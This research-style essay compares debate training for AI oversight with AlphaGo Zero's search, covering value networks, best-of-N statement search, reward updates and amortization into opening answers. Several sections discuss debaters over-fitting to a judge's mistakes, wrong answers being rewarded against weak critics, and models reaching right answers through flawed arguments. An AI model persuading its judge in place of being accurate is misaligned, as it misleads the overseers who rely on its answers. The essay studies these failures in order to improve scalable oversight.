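$$P_\theta(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}\right)$$

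where $x$ is the prompt, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it was before DPO, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training reduces the cross-entropy between the two preferences, with a small extra term that makes the better speech more likely. Using the judge's confidence directly as $r$ worked better than using its logarithm or its log-odds; models trained on those two versions won only 41% to 42% of their debates against it.

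The debater was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. Each of two training rounds added 7,512 pairs of speeches from 1,252 questions, which required about 10,000 finished and judged debates. The tests used 433 other questions. The model's win rate against the other versions saved during training rose from 31% to 67%, and it beat its starting version 82.5% of the time. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, even though no reward depended on the correct answer. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge did not produce a similar gain.

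Across all the saved versions, the judge was right in an average of 77% of debates and 68% of consultancies. But it was right 75% of the time when it read two consultants side by side, although neither had seen the other's speeches. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from reading both cases rather than from rebuttal. This matters for the comparison with Go, where a move's value depends largely on how it constrains the replies.

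### Value networks and group averages

A true estimate of $V(s)$ often does appear in reinforcement learning, but as an aid to training. Suppose that a proposer usually gets 0.9 from a certain point in a debate and this time gets 0.75. The reward is high, but the latest statement did worse than usual. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, usually trains a value network alongside the policy and compares each reward with the network's forecast. The comparison removes much of the noise from the updates. (Engineers often call this network the "critic", which has nothing to do with the critic in a debate.)

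A network that forecasts the judge's verdict from an unfinished debate is the closest equivalent to AlphaGo Zero's $v$. But while AlphaGo Zero uses $v$ in every simulation of every search, this network does not influence which statement a debater chooses, and developers can discard it after training.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training debaters with PPO. Each side made one argument without seeing the other's, and the reward was the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers after both arguments. The update does not describe a value network, which would have had little to forecast between the question and the verdict because each side argued only once.

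Some newer algorithms don't use a value network. Instead, they sample a group of replies to the same prompt and compare each reward with the group's average. Kenton and colleagues sample debates in a way that suits this method. For each problem, they pick one turn at random and fix everything before it. The model then writes several alternative statements for that turn, and each resulting debate continues once to the end and goes to the judge. If four rebuttals from the same point receive rewards of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, their mean of 0.625 estimates $V$ before the rebuttal, and the first two did better than expected. Their reinforcement learning algorithm is proprietary, so it may not update the model in the same way as these newer algorithms.

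An average like this applies only to one transcript, but a search needs estimates for new transcripts, which a trained value function can give. Playing the debate to the end once after each statement is more like the random playouts of older Go programs, except that the full policy makes the remaining moves.

### The judge's opinion halfway through

Khan and colleagues did choose arguments by evaluating an unfinished debate. Their debaters, like those of Arnesen and colleagues, had read a story that the judge had not. In their main comparisons, a debater wrote 16 candidate arguments at each turn, a model in the judge's position scored each one by the log-probability it gave to the debater's answer, and the highest-scoring argument was used. Both sides spoke at once, so the opponent's argument for that turn was not available when the candidates were scored. The researchers used a placeholder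 instead, in which the opponent merely claimed to have the better answer.

This method, best-of-N sampling, resembles a search one move deep, with the judge's current belief in place of a value function. That belief leaves out everything the opponent is about to say, so it isn't a forecast. In an example from the paper, two candidates for the same side have log-probabilities of about −0.00015 and −0.048, or beliefs of 99.98% and 95.4%. The opponent's candidates, also scored against a placeholder, could get equally high beliefs, whereas true values for the two sides would have to add up to 1.

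Radhakrishnan used the same shortcut but noted that a better approximation would be to write N arguments for each side and keep those that win most often against the other side's. The shortcut worked well, and in both projects debaters won more often as N increased. Choosing among arguments for one side requires only ranking them correctly, so it does no harm if every score is too high by a similar amount. Choosing between two answers, as in the toy tree, is much more sensitive to the error, because the judge may at first overrate one answer more than the other.

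Khan and colleagues also found that scores fell from round to round for the side with the wrong answer and rose for the side with the right one. Someone who had read the story could have taken this shift into account in the first round, but the scoring model, like the judge, had not read it. A good value function for debate would probably need access to the information the debaters have.

Other evidence suggests that a judge's early opinions are reasonably accurate. Arnesen and colleagues trained separate debaters for a single turn, and the judge was as accurate on their debates as on two-turn ones. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, model judges did best after one or two rounds, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo got clearly worse after that. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also points to a procedure that needs less computation for tasks with checkable answers, consisting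 only of an answer, a critique and a verdict. If judges are equally accurate early and late, the early belief may be an adequate forecast of the final verdict.

But accuracy measures agreement with the truth, while a value function has to agree with the final verdict. Early and late judgements that are each right 77% of the time could still disagree in as many as 46% of debates if they are wrong about different questions, so none of these averages measures how often individual verdicts change.

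How often they change also depends on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives an example in its title. Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges, and none said they usually decided after the first round. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their model judge may be hard to persuade. Their critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but was slow to learn how to bring the judge to the correct verdict. Noisy verdicts could also explain this. If a judge never changed its verdict, its early belief would be a perfect value function, and the debate would be pointless.

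### What debate loses without a learned value

Without a learned value like AlphaGo Zero's $v$ to score unfinished debates, a search has to run every branch to the end and have the judge score it. The digit experiment of Irving and colleagues used 10,000 rollouts before each of six moves, so a single game required 60,000 evaluations by the judge. This was practical because a move was one pixel and the judge was a small classifier. With the eight votes per debate that Kenton and colleagues use, a search of 1,600 simulations before one statement would require 12,800 judgements, and a language model would also have to write the rest of every debate. Stopping early and having the judge score the unfinished debate would take less computation, but in the toy tree the search would then select W.

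A learned value would also help assign credit within a debate. Kenton and colleagues give Alice's rebuttal the same reward as her solution. In the toy tree, a proposer who opens with R, hears the reply r1 and then picks the worse rebuttal gets 0.4 instead of the 0.7 that the better rebuttal would have given. The opening was right and the rebuttal lost the 0.3, but a single final reward doesn't separate the effects of the two moves. Sampling several rebuttals from the same point does separate them, but it requires running more debates to the end.

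Training a value function for debate would be simple in principle. Each partial transcript of a finished debate could be labeled with the final verdict, just as each position in a Go game is labeled with the eventual winner. The value function would need constant updating as the debaters changed, as it does in Go. Nobody seems to have published such a model for partial debates in 2025 or 2026. One likely reason is that current training debates have only two or three statements, so stopping early would save very little. It would save much more in a debate of twenty statements.

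## What makes the debaters better, and is it like tree search?

Debate training usually has no search for the model to imitate, so something else has to make the debaters better. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano describes AlphaGo Zero's training in general terms that make the comparison easier. An ordinary reinforcement learner takes a reward function and maximises it. AlphaGo Zero instead applies an *improvement operator* to its policy and trains the policy to match the result. If $I$ is the operator and $\pi_k$ is the policy after $k$ rounds of training, then

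$$\pi_{k+1} \approx I(\pi_k)$$

In Go, the policy improvement operator $I$ is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Christiano calls its output a "moving target", because a stronger policy makes the next search stronger. The process settles at a *fixed point*, $\pi^* = I(\pi^*)$, where search no longer changes the policy.

Christiano was interested in safety. If an operator made a policy more capable without making its aims worse, applying it repeatedly could produce a powerful and safe system. He thought that MCTS aimed at a simple goal in the real world would not meet this condition, but that letting a well-meaning policy think for longer might.

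### Expert iteration, with and without a score

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) calls this kind of training *expert iteration* and applies it to the board game Hex. A slow tree search is the expert, and a fast neural network is the apprentice that learns to imitate it. The network in turn improves the search by directing it toward promising moves, estimating the value of positions, or both.

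*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains why the method needs both search and a network. Search can plan well from one position but learns nothing that carries over to others, whereas a network generalises. The paper also distinguishes one-step from multi-step improvement. A one-step improvement picks the best move assuming the player will then play as before. Tree search makes a multi-step improvement because it also improves the later moves in each line.

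Amplification follows the same pattern but has no win condition, and its improvement operator is a person working with copies of the model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* identifies this lack of an external objective as the key difference from expert iteration. In Go, the search optimises the result under the rules, whereas in amplification a good answer is defined only by how the person splits questions and combines the answers.

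Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested amplification on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network, with a short program in place of the person. The model needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification took slightly more training steps than supervised learning and about twice the computation per question. Amplification can therefore drive learning without anyone scoring the final answers, at least when a program can split the task up reliably.

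Unlike amplification, debate has an external score, the verdict. But Irving and colleagues did not specify an improvement operator for debate. Three procedures could serve as one.

| Procedure | What goes in | What comes out | What the model learns to imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search in Go | A position, a policy and a value function | Move probabilities for that position | Those probabilities |
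| Reinforcement learning on verdicts | Sampled debates and their verdicts | Slightly different weights | Nothing |
| Search over statements | Many possible answers, critiques and rebuttals, with a verdict on each combination | A preferred statement at each turn | Nothing, unless someone adds a training step |
| Debate as a chooser between answers | Several opening answers to one question, and debates about each | One answer | That answer |

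### Reinforcement learning on verdicts

Most debate training uses reinforcement learning. The model debates itself, the judge scores the result, and an update makes the model more likely to produce the statements that did better than average. The model learns only from statements it has already produced and has no separate target to imitate.

The toy tree from earlier gives an idea of how small one such update can be. Suppose the proposer has opened with the wrong answer W, and the critic finds the strong reply w1 only 10% of the time. The critic gets 0.7 for w1 and 0.1 for w2, an average of 0.16. In a simple policy that stores one adjustable score $\theta_s$ for each reply $s$, and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax, the average policy-gradient update is

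$$\Delta\theta_s = \eta\,\pi(s)\,\big(r(s) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\pi(s)$ is the reply's current probability, $r(s)$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward. With $\eta = 1$, the score for w1 rises by 0.054 and the score for w2 falls by the same amount. The probability of w1 goes from 10% to 11%.

A critic that could search would compare replies before using one. Even if it only drew ten replies and kept the one with the best result, it would use w1 in 65% of debates, because the chance of missing w1 ten times is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. Each step of reinforcement learning improves the critic much less, but the improvements accumulate, and the critic needs no extra computation when it speaks.

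Kenton and colleagues use a sampling scheme they call *prefix-then-diverge*, which branches each debate at one random turn and plays every branch out once. In a debate with a solution, a critique and a rebuttal, each turn has a one-in-three chance of being the branching point. The update uses only the alternative statements at that turn and treats the text before it, the prefix, as given.

Suppose there are eight alternatives. The scheme then always produces eight finished debates. The model writes 24 statements if the branching happens at the solution and 10 if it happens at the rebuttal. Branching eight ways at all three turns would give 512 finished debates and 584 statements.

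The alternatives branch off from a common point, a little like a tree search, so that they all respond to the same text and can be compared fairly. But the model never goes back to the branching point to play the best alternative, and later computation doesn't concentrate on the promising branches. Each update is also based on the other turns following the current policy, so it is a one-step improvement in the terms of *Policy Gradient Search*. A stronger combination of opening and rebuttal has to emerge over many updates.

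Arnesen and colleagues' training method is slightly closer to imitation, because the model learns to match a target preference. But that target covers only two speeches the model happened to write, while AlphaGo Zero's target covers every legal move.

### Searching over statements

Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, ran a real search over statements and described it in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). They wanted to see, using little compute, where debate training would lead before running it. They worried that, on questions that are hard to check, models might become convincing faster than they become accurate. They sampled many statements from a model and worked out what would happen if each player chose the better ones, without updating the model's weights.

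For each question, the model writes $N = 50$ solutions, $M = 50$ critiques of each solution, and $R = 20$ rebuttals to each critique. This takes about 52,500 calls to the model, for 50 solutions, 2,500 critiques and 50,000 rebuttals. A weaker model judges every complete debate by answering "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the judge's probability of "yes" divided by its combined probability of "yes" and "no".

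The researchers then calculate the effect of best-of-$n$ sampling without drawing any new samples. If the pool holds $N$ solutions, ranked from 1 for the lowest score to $N$ for the highest, a best-of-$n$ proposer picks the solution with rank $k$ with probability

$$p_n(k) = \left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the chance that none of the $n$ draws ranks above $k$. The second is the chance that they all rank below $k$, in which case the proposer never drew that solution. In a pool of 50, a best-of-10 proposer picks the top solution 18% of the time, one of the top five 65% of the time, and one from the bottom half about 0.1% of the time. Raising $n$ makes the player a stronger optimiser, and with $n = 1$ it picks at random.

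To evaluate the tree, the calculation starts from the last statement, as in the toy example. Without rebuttals, it has four steps:

1. For each solution $a$, rank the critiques with the order reversed, because the critic wants a low score. The same formula then gives the probability $q_m(c \mid a)$ that a best-of-$m$ critic uses critique $c$.
2. Average the judge's scores $J(a,c)$ with those probabilities to get the value of the solution against that critic:

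$$V_m(a) = \sum_c q_m(c \mid a)\, J(a,c)$$

3. Rank the solutions by $V_m(a)$ and apply the best-of-$n$ formula to get the proposer's choice.
4. Check how often that choice is correct. This is the proposal accuracy.

If the debate includes rebuttals, a similar average is first taken over the rebuttals to each critique. As $n$ and $m$ grow, the proposer's choice approaches the solution that maximises $\min_c J(a,c)$, which is the minimax choice within the sampled tree.

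Optimising the critic should help the proposer choose the right opening. In the toy tree, W was more rewarding than R against a critic that found its best reply only 10% of the time. If that critic keeps the best of ten replies, the value of W drops to 0.51 and that of R to 0.73, so an optimised proposer correctly chooses R.

Khan and colleagues used a placeholder for the opponent's reply, but Arcadia Alignment scores each solution against actual critiques, so its procedure is the closest of the three to a game-tree search. It differs from MCTS because it puts the same effort into every solution, even hopeless ones, and plays every branch to the end. The researchers considered MCTS as an approximation that would take less compute, but the part of the tree that MCTS explores depends on how strongly each player optimises. With a complete sampled tree, they could vary $n$ and $m$ afterwards.

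With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater, the statements cost about $500 per question and the judging about $3. The main experiments used 28 questions, drawn from LiveCodeBench programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles, and miniF2F theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The researchers picked questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly more than 5% but at most 60% of the time, which left room for improvement.

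### What the search found

Arcadia Alignment reports accuracy gains of 20 to 40% from best-of-10 selection. How much selection helped depended on the game. When the proposer optimised against the judge with no critic, accuracy on the ARC puzzles rose by about 20 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, the proposer won more often but its accuracy fell, so it was over-fitting to the judge's mistakes. Adding a critic countered this on LiveCodeBench and miniF2F, lowering the win rate and raising accuracy. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC but lowered it on miniF2F, where the proposer's win rate rose more sharply.

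A critique also gives the judge more text from a stronger model, so the gains might have come from the extra computation alone. To test this, the researchers gave a proposer without a critic enough extra thinking to match the longest debate. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC, but the extra thinking did better on miniF2F, which suggests that formal proofs depend more on a long chain of thought than on outside criticism. In two of the three domains, optimising the longer solutions against the judge still led to over-fitting.

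The most surprising result was that having the critic choose the best of ten critiques, instead of using its first, made no detectable difference to accuracy. The same was true of rebuttals. Both the toy tree and the usual argument that debate needs strong opposition imply that the difference should be large.

The null result is weak evidence, though. When the proposer optimises only a little, a better critic can't help much. When the critic optimises heavily, the estimates depend on only a few of the sampled critiques and become noisy. The researchers conclude that they can't tell from their data whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful. Optimising the critic might matter on harder questions, or once the proposer has learned to exploit an ordinary critic. In preliminary training runs, Kenton and colleagues found that critics that didn't train alongside the proposer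 were no better than no critic. The two results are compatible, because a proposer in training can adapt to a fixed critic over many updates, while the best-of-N proposer only selects from solutions that the original model wrote.

A follow-up analysis posted beneath the report offers another explanation. Drawing more critiques helped a lot by giving a more reliable average of how well a solution stands up to ordinary criticism, while the benefit from finding one unusually damaging critique was minimal, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. A noisy judge will occasionally give a good solution a terrible score by mistake, and a critic that always picks the lowest score will find that case. Silver and colleagues gave a similar reason for using averages instead of minimax in AlphaZero.

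Results varied a lot by question. A stronger critic did help on five of the ten LiveCodeBench problems, mostly by producing numerical counterexamples. One problem asks for the expected number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree with $N$ arms of length $M$, starting from the centre. The proposer's program used the formula $NM(NM + N - 1)$, which matched the sample case but is wrong in general. In a weak critique, the critic calculated 6 steps for two arms of length one and reported that the formula also gave 6. The judge put the chance that the program was correct at 59%. In a stronger critique, the critic calculated 4 steps for the same case and reported a contradiction, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

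The true answer for that case is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first end and four more on average to reach the other. Both critiques got the arithmetic wrong. The stronger one was right that the formula fails, and it earned the critic a correct verdict, but the calculation that persuaded the judge was false. Selecting for successful critiques therefore doesn't by itself ensure that their reasoning is sound.

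On another problem, even the strongest critique didn't include an input that broke a faulty program. It described a possible flaw and then went through examples that the program handled correctly. Optimising the critic lowered accuracy on this problem.

Several features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about training. The debaters had no hidden reasoning, so a critic often listed several false flaws before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust it. The judge answered in a single word. When the researchers let it reason on LiveCodeBench and sampled it eight times, accuracy rose in the game without a critic, but the other conclusions held. They found similar patterns on 30 more typical questions and with other models, but did not test how sensitive the results were to the debaters' prompts.

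The largest limitation of best-of-N is that it selects statements separately for each question, while a trained model could learn one trick that persuades the judge on every question. Kenton and colleagues suggest this could happen because a judge's exploitable errors may be much the same across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. Best-of-N can also only select statements already in the pool, whereas repeated training can gradually make other statements likely.

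### Debate as a chooser between answers

Debate most closely resembles expert iteration when it serves to pick an answer that the model then learns to give directly. The loop would run as follows:

1. The model writes several opening answers to a question.
2. It debates each answer many times, and the judge scores the debates.
3. The answer with the best average score becomes the target.
4. The model trains to give that answer immediately, and the process repeats with the new model.

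The debates act as the slow expert, and the policy that writes opening answers is the apprentice. The probabilities Arcadia Alignment calculates for the 50 solutions would be a suitable training target, much like the move probabilities from AlphaGo Zero's visit counts. The researchers measured how good the choice was but did not train a model on it.

This loop resembles reinforcement learning on verdicts. When prefix-then-diverge branches at the opening, the model also writes several answers, debates each one and then favours those that did well. But prefix-then-diverge holds only one debate per answer, and it changes the policy slightly instead of copying the winner outright.

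That difference affects how many debates each answer needs. Suppose that, in the toy tree, the model opens with R half the time and the critic finds its best reply half the time. The right answer R then scores 0.7 or 0.8, averaging 0.75, and the wrong answer W scores 0.3 or 0.9, averaging 0.6. If a chooser draws ten answers, debates each once and keeps the highest scorer, it picks W 94% of the time, because a single 0.9 beats any score R can get. If it debates each answer 50 times and compares averages, it almost always picks R. Gradual reinforcement learning doesn't have this problem, because W's high and low scores average out over many updates. A chooser that copies the winner outright has to debate each answer many times, which takes a lot of compute.

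The chooser also trains only the opening answer. In AlphaGo Zero, every position in a game gets its own search and training target, so the program learns replies as well as first moves. In this loop, the critic would need separate training, or the model would imitate answers that had survived only weak criticism.

*Synthesizing amplification and debate* proposes a hybrid in which each debater is a person with access to the model, as in amplification. On every turn, the model trains both on a reward for winning the debate and on imitating the argument that the person and the model made together. A designer can vary the weight on each signal, from pure debate to pure amplification.

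Discussing that proposal, a commenter questioned whether the two signals agree. Suppose the model advises someone playing rock-paper-scissors who dislikes paper, and who plays rock a third of the time when told to play paper. For the person to play each option a third of the time, which is the unbeatable strategy, the model must recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%. The imitation signal, however, pulls the model towards what the person plays. If the model only imitated, its share of paper would shrink by a third every round, towards a fixed point where the player never plays paper and is easy to beat. The proposal's author replied that he mainly wanted the process to end in amplification, and that he expected the model and the assisted person to become nearly identical eventually. The example still shows that an operator's fixed point need not be the game's equilibrium.

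### Improving the verdict and improving the answer

All of these procedures improve a debater's expected verdict, which isn't the same as making its answers more accurate. A little mathematics shows when the second follows from the first. Let $V(a)$ be the expected verdict for opening answer $a$, and let $y(a)$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Suppose that training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\eta V(a)}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a small step $\eta$, the changes in the average verdict and in proposal accuracy are approximately

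$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[V] \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Var}(V), \qquad \Delta\,\mathbb{E}[y] \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(V, y)$$

The average verdict never gets worse, because a variance can't be negative. The change in accuracy is a covariance, which can be negative, so accuracy improves only if correct answers tend to get better verdicts than wrong ones, among the answers the model currently gives. In the toy tree, with R and W equally likely, the covariance is −0.0125 when the critic finds its best reply 10% of the time, so the update makes the model less accurate. When the critic finds that reply 90% of the time, the covariance is +0.0875, and the same update makes the model more accurate.

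This doesn't require a very accurate judge. Arcadia Alignment points out that the judge only has to be informative on average, and that proposal accuracy can rise even when the judge's accuracy doesn't. But the covariance can change during training. At first, many wrong answers are obviously wrong, and favouring the winners removes them. The wrong answers that remain are increasingly the ones the judge tends to pick, so an update that used to help can start to do harm.

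Go's rules prevent this failure. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* observed that every game of Go has a real winner, even when both players move at random, so AlphaGo Zero can train its estimates on true results at every stage. In a debate between two poor debaters, the only result is the judge's opinion.

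## Does the opening answer stand in for the whole debate?

Irving and colleagues thought that people using a debate-trained system wouldn't need to hold debates. They write that at test time "it suffices to stop" once the debaters have stated their answers. Given a résumé and the question "Should we interview Eve?", the trained model would answer yes or no. A robot would need a debate about each action during training, but afterwards it could act without one. They add that the model could still simulate debates before answering, to strengthen its answers.

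If the opening answer can stand in for the whole debate, debating takes a lot of computation during training but adds none afterwards. This is *amortization*, which means doing a computation during training so that one pass of the trained model approximates its result later. AlphaGo Zero's policy $p$ amortizes tree search.

### Why the opening might carry the result

In the game of Kenton and colleagues, Alice's reward is the share of votes she gets after Bob has attacked her solution. If the solution contains a mistake that Bob can find and the judge can recognise, the reward is low, and training makes such solutions less likely. Alice doesn't need to hear the objection when she answers a new question, because similar objections have already lowered her reward many times. With enough practice, she should open with the answer that best survives attack, which is the one with the highest expected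 verdict $V(a)$.

In the holiday example, a traveller who hears only Alice's first answer would then benefit from Bob's objections without hearing any of them.

The 2018 game produces two opening answers, but the traveller can only go to one place. If both debaters play well, the answers should be equally good, so the traveller can follow either. If one is worse, only the rest of the debate could have revealed which. The proposer–critic game avoids this problem because Bob doesn't give an answer.

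### Imitating a search or learning from results

A policy can learn the results of lookahead by imitating a search, as AlphaGo Zero's $p$ does, or by training only on the outcomes of its games, as a debater does.

Go programs have also learned from results. Silver and colleagues describe how DeepMind trained AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. Its policy network first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved through policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which makes moves more likely when they lead to wins. The program used tree search only after training, when it played. AlphaGo Zero's main innovation was to put the search inside the training loop.

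That change seems to have mattered a great deal in board games. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced AlphaZero's successor MuZero, described methods without lookahead as far from the state of the art in chess and Go.

Part of the advantage of searching during training is speed. If the policy gives a strong move a probability of 1%, a search can immediately set a target of, say, 60%, whereas a learner that relies on results raises the probability a little at a time.

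Imitation also lets you measure how far the network lags behind the search, by comparing $p$ with the search probabilities $\pi$ for the same position. Debate training never computes such a target, so you can't tell from the training data how far Alice's opening falls short of the one a set of debates would have selected.

Alice has one advantage over a raw Go network because she reasons privately before she writes her solution, while the network gives its move in a single pass. She may think of an objection, decide that it is sound and change her answer, so part of the debate might move into her reasoning. If it does, her opening is closer to the simulated debates that Irving and colleagues mention than to AlphaGo Zero's $p$. But this reasoning takes computation every time she answers, so some of the debate's computation would remain after training.

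### When the wrong answer pays

The toy tree introduced earlier shows what an opening can absorb. Let $p$ now stand for the probability that the critic finds its best reply, and suppose that the proposer always chooses the better rebuttal. The expected verdicts for the wrong answer W and the right answer R are then

$$V(W) = 0.3p + 0.9(1-p) = 0.9 - 0.6p$$

$$V(R) = 0.7p + 0.8(1-p) = 0.8 - 0.1p$$

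W is the better opening when $0.9 - 0.6p > 0.8 - 0.1p$, which simplifies to $p < 0.2$. A proposer that trains against a critic with $p = 0.1$ should therefore open with W every time, and more training against that critic wouldn't help. The opening would be wrong even though it perfectly summarized the debates the proposer had been through.

A critic's skill may also vary with the answer it faces. If it finds the best reply to W with probability $p_W$ and the best reply to R with probability $p_R$, W pays better whenever

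$$p_W < \frac{1 + p_R}{6}$$

If a critic finds the strongest objection to W less than a third of the time, W wins even if the critic always finds the strongest objection to the right answer. A critic could therefore perform well on average and still leave the proposer with a bad opening answer, if it performs poorly against the answer the judge overrates.

The value of an opening also depends on the proposer's skill in later turns. If the proposer picks its rebuttals at random, W is worth $0.8 - 0.55p$ and R is worth $0.7 - 0.15p$, so W is the better opening for any $p$ below 0.25. The right answer loses some of its value because the proposer defends it badly, even though a user who sees only the opening never needs that defence.

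The opening therefore summarises how the two debaters played against each other in training, in front of their training judge, rather than the minimax values. If researchers later build a much better critic, the old proposer will keep giving the same openings until it trains against that critic.

### What the user no longer sees

Even if Alice has learned to choose the right answer, the user sees only the answer she chose. Irving and colleagues say in their holiday example that someone who sees only "Alaska" can't tell whether a better answer exists. This is still true after training. The judge had reason to believe Alice because Bob had tried to refute her and failed, but the user has to trust that the training worked.

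*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* measured what judges believed before and after a debate, which separates the debate's effect from what they already knew. Debate made people more accurate, so a person would often be better off reading the whole debate than only the opening answer. The results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the fall was not statistically significant at the 5% level. An AI system that checks Alice's answers might therefore lose nothing without the debate.

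How much evidence is lost also depends on what counts as the opening. "Alaska" is one word, but in Kenton and colleagues' game, Alice opens with a worked solution that the user can read. Bob learned to attack skipped steps and unjustified claims, so Alice has some reason to spell out her steps. But the reward depends on the final answer, not the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues warn that a model could reach the right answer through a flawed argument, and their accuracy figures wouldn't show it. Someone who checks the answer by reading the solution might then follow an argument that doesn't support it.

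AlphaGo Zero's move probabilities $p$ don't come with evidence either, but a novice who doubts a move can have two copies of the program play the game out. A user could similarly ask for a debate about an answer, if the developer has kept a working critic.

### Does learning to debate use up capacity?

A model has a limited number of parameters. If some of them must store the skills of attacking and defending answers, fewer may be left for storing the answers. Irving and colleagues themselves worry that this would make debate-trained systems weaker than systems trained in other ways, and that developers would choose the stronger ones.

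"AI Safety via Debate" gives three replies. First, training directly for the answer often means training extra parts too. Policy-gradient methods usually train a value network that nobody uses afterwards, and amplification trains a model to ask subquestions, although users need only the part that answers them. Second, the paper suggests that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think, so a strong model might learn to do it anyway. Third, answers that no model can explain or defend may be too dangerous to use, even if they are right more often.

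The first reply works best when the proposer and the critic are separate networks, because the developer can set the critic aside after training, like a value network. Kenton and colleagues use one set of weights for both. This halves the memory the players need, but the deployed model still contains the critic. They note that learning one role may interfere with learning the other, but they didn't measure this. Debate training did take longer to reach its best accuracy, but they had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice. Both would slow learning even if capacity were unlimited.

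AlphaGo Zero gives some reason to expect that learning to solve problems and learning to criticize solutions will help each other rather than interfere. Earlier versions had separate policy and value networks. When Silver and colleagues combined them, the single network was slightly worse at predicting moves, but its value estimates improved and the program gained around 600 points on Elo, a standard measure of playing strength. They attribute part of the gain to faster computation and more of it to the two tasks pushing the network towards features useful for both. Solving a problem and finding a mistake in a solution also have a lot in common. But the critic has an incentive to attack correct solutions too, and it's not obvious that learning to do this helps with solving problems.

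The second reply has held up well in one respect, because models that reason at length before answering now have room to criticise their own drafts. But we can't determine from the capacity argument whether debate training improves that criticism.

### How much a raw policy loses in board games

In board games, a trained network can play much worse without search. After training AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, Silver and colleagues entered it in a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move. They also entered its raw network, which played the move with the highest $p$ without searching. The full program reached an Elo rating of 5,185 and the raw network 3,055.

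On the Elo scale, a player rated $d$ points below an opponent can expect to score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A difference of 200 points gives the stronger player about 75%. Taken literally, a difference of 2,130 points means that the raw network would win about one game in 200,000. Nobody should trust the formula that far out, but the network clearly had no realistic chance against the program that contained it.

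It was still a good player. AlphaGo Fan, the program that first beat a professional, used search and had a rating of 3,144, only 89 points higher. After two years of progress, a network could play nearly as well without search.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, made similar comparisons in chess. They also deliberately tried to amortize a search. They had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position from 10 million human games. This produced about 15 billion evaluations and would have taken a single machine 8,864 days. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the evaluations. To play, the transformer scores each legal move and picks the best, without looking further ahead.

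The table gives the tournament ratings. "Policy" means the program plays the move its policy network rates highest. "Value" means it tries each legal move and uses its value network to evaluate the resulting position. Go and chess ratings are on different scales, so only the differences within each game are worth comparing.

| Program | Network used alone | Rating without search | Rating with search | Difference |
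|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | Policy | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | Policy | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | Value | 1,992 | 2,470 | 478 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Policy | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Value | 2,418 | 2,858 | 440 |
| 270-million-parameter transformer (chess) | Predicted move values | 2,299 | 2,711 (Stockfish) | 412 |

The transformer came closest to the search it had learned from, but it was still 412 points weaker, which means it would score only about 9% against that search. In separate online games against people, it played at grandmaster level. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that "perfect distillation is still beyond reach". Making the network larger helped less and less. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling the size from there added 40. The researchers warn against reading too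 much into comparisons between families of programs, which differed in their training and in the information they had about each game.

The differences also depend on how much the full program searches. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero ran only 400 simulations per move in these tests. With more, their ratings would probably have been higher, and further above those of their raw networks.

In both chess programs, the value network chose better moves than the policy network. In debate, a model's first answer corresponds to the policy. If someone trained a separate model to predict verdicts, the debating model could write several answers and give the one with the best predicted verdict. This would take more computation than writing one answer but much less than running a set of debates, and it might close part of the gap between the first answer and the one reached through debate.

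Developers have continued to improve chess networks since. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) trains a transformer to play well rather than to copy a search engine. But these results, from 2017 to 2024, come from games with exact rules, and they can't predict how much is lost in debate by relying on the opening answer alone.

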